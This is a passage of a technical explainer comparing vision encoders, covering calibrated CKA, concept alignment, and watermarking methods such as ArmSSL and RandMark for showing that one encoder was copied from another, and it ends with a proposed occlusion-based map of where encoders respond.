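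The researchers also tried matching only the distributions of two encoders' concepts, without telling the method which embeddings came from the same image. On real embeddings, this failed to match individual images. It can fail because different encoders can have identical distributions. The colour and shape encoders, for example, both output 1 half of the time and −1 the other half. In their tests, giving the method the correct pairing for as little as 1% of the data fixed the problem. The researchers checked their score by asking people to pick the set of images that matched a concept from another encoder. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for concepts with good scores as for a control without alignment training.

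Changing the similarity measure can change which encoders look unusual. In earlier work, masked autoencoders, such as StegGuard's third original encoder, had surprisingly low similarity to other encoders. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares sparse features instead of whole embeddings, measuring how much each image's ten nearest neighbours overlap between encoders, and most of that gap disappears. A low similarity score for whole embeddings therefore doesn't prove that two encoders lack shared features.

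### Evidence that one encoder derives from another

Shared features are weak evidence of copying, because encoders trained on similar photographs tend to learn similar features. Radwan (2026), in *The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders*, measured how far a calibrated version of CKA can identify related models. The calibration shuffles the images of one encoder 200 times, so that the rows no longer correspond, and records the score τ that only 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

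(observed CKA − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. An observed score of 0.80 with τ = 0.50 becomes 0.60.

A random pair of models from the same family scored higher than a random unrelated pair 92% of the time (an AUC of 0.92). But "family" here includes models that merely have a similar architecture. In a separate test, seven ResNet-50s trained independently with different recipes also clustered together.

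| Pairs compared | Median calibrated CKA |
|---|---|
| Same family | 0.669 |
| Unrelated | 0.547 |
| Independently trained ResNet-50s | 0.776 |
| Different architectures, same test | 0.635 |

The third row matters most in a dispute over copying because its encoders are independent and still score high. A suspect encoder with the original's architecture could therefore reach a similar score without being a copy.

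Radwan also tested eight checkpoints derived from known parents. Calibrated CKA identified the right parent for only four. It matched copies compressed to 8-bit weights to their parents, with scores of 0.97 to 0.99, but it matched copies of EfficientNet-B0 to MobileNetV3, a different architecture, and failed after pruning removed 90% of the weights. The AUC for lineage was 0.678. Simulated changes to the embeddings had given perfect recovery, so simulations are a poor substitute for real copies.

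CKA also can't show which of two related encoders came first, because it gives the same score in either order. Calibration can't fix this. A method that compares the encoders' weights directly correctly identified the earlier encoder in three of four pairs, but random guessing would do at least as well 31% of the time.

Watermarking offers stronger evidence of copying, but the owner has to plan for it. *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes an encoder so that an image's embedding is at right angles to the embedding of the same image with a secret trigger added. An ordinary encoder gives the two nearly the same embedding, so a low cosine similarity indicates that a suspect encoder is a copy. If a thief offers only a classifier built on the encoder, the owner checks whether the trigger shifts the classifier's confidence. In earlier schemes, the embeddings of triggered images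 formed a tight cluster that a thief could find, so ArmSSL spreads them among the embeddings of ordinary images.

*RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) trains an encoder to carry a 32-bit message in its embeddings of 1,000 chosen images. An image counts as a match if the network that reads the message gets at most about five bits wrong. For DINOv2, the match rate was 87% after fine-tuning for classification, 75% after fine-tuning for segmentation, and 100% after pruning 20% or 40% of the weights. It was 0% for CLIP and for a separate DINOv2 model with registers. Two fingerprinting methods designed for classifiers, which leave the original model unchanged, matched at most about 2% on the fine-tuned copies.

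These results support a claim of descent much better than a similarity score does, because an independent encoder is unlikely to reproduce a random message. But both methods alter the original before release, so they can't help an owner whose unmarked encoder is already in circulation. Such an owner can still use StegGuard's messages or any of the similarity measures.

### What location adds

None of these scores shows where in a particular photograph two encoders respond. RSVC can establish that a network has a concept for pink squares, but the squares were at random positions, so a map is needed to locate the response in each picture. Maps can also suggest what to test next. If two encoders' maps differ mainly in the background, a researcher can change the background and measure the embeddings again.

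It is possible to measure location and features together, with embeddings alone:

1. Divide a large set of images into a grid, and cover one cell at a time.
2. For each encoder and cell, record the shift f(x') − f(x) for every image.
3. Average the squared length of the shifts in each cell. This gives a map without gradients.
4. Calculate debiased CKA between the two encoders' shifts, separately for each cell.

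The colour and shape encoders' maps both have high values at the top left, but the shifts there have a CKA of 0 before debiasing, so the encoders use the same region for different features. In the two-channel example, the two maps peak in different corners. If covering each cell affects only the channel active there, the CKA is still 1 in both corners, because the two encoders' shifts within each cell differ only by a constant factor. These encoders extract the same features but weight them differently.

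This procedure combines existing methods and still needs testing on real encoders. With 1,000 images and a 7 by 7 grid, it takes 50,000 runs of each encoder, including the clean images. Covering a cell has the drawbacks of any occlusion, although subtracting the column means in CKA removes the part of the response to the covering patch that is the same in every image. Step 4 should leave out cells where one encoder's output barely changes, because CKA does not account for the size of the shifts and would mostly compare noise.
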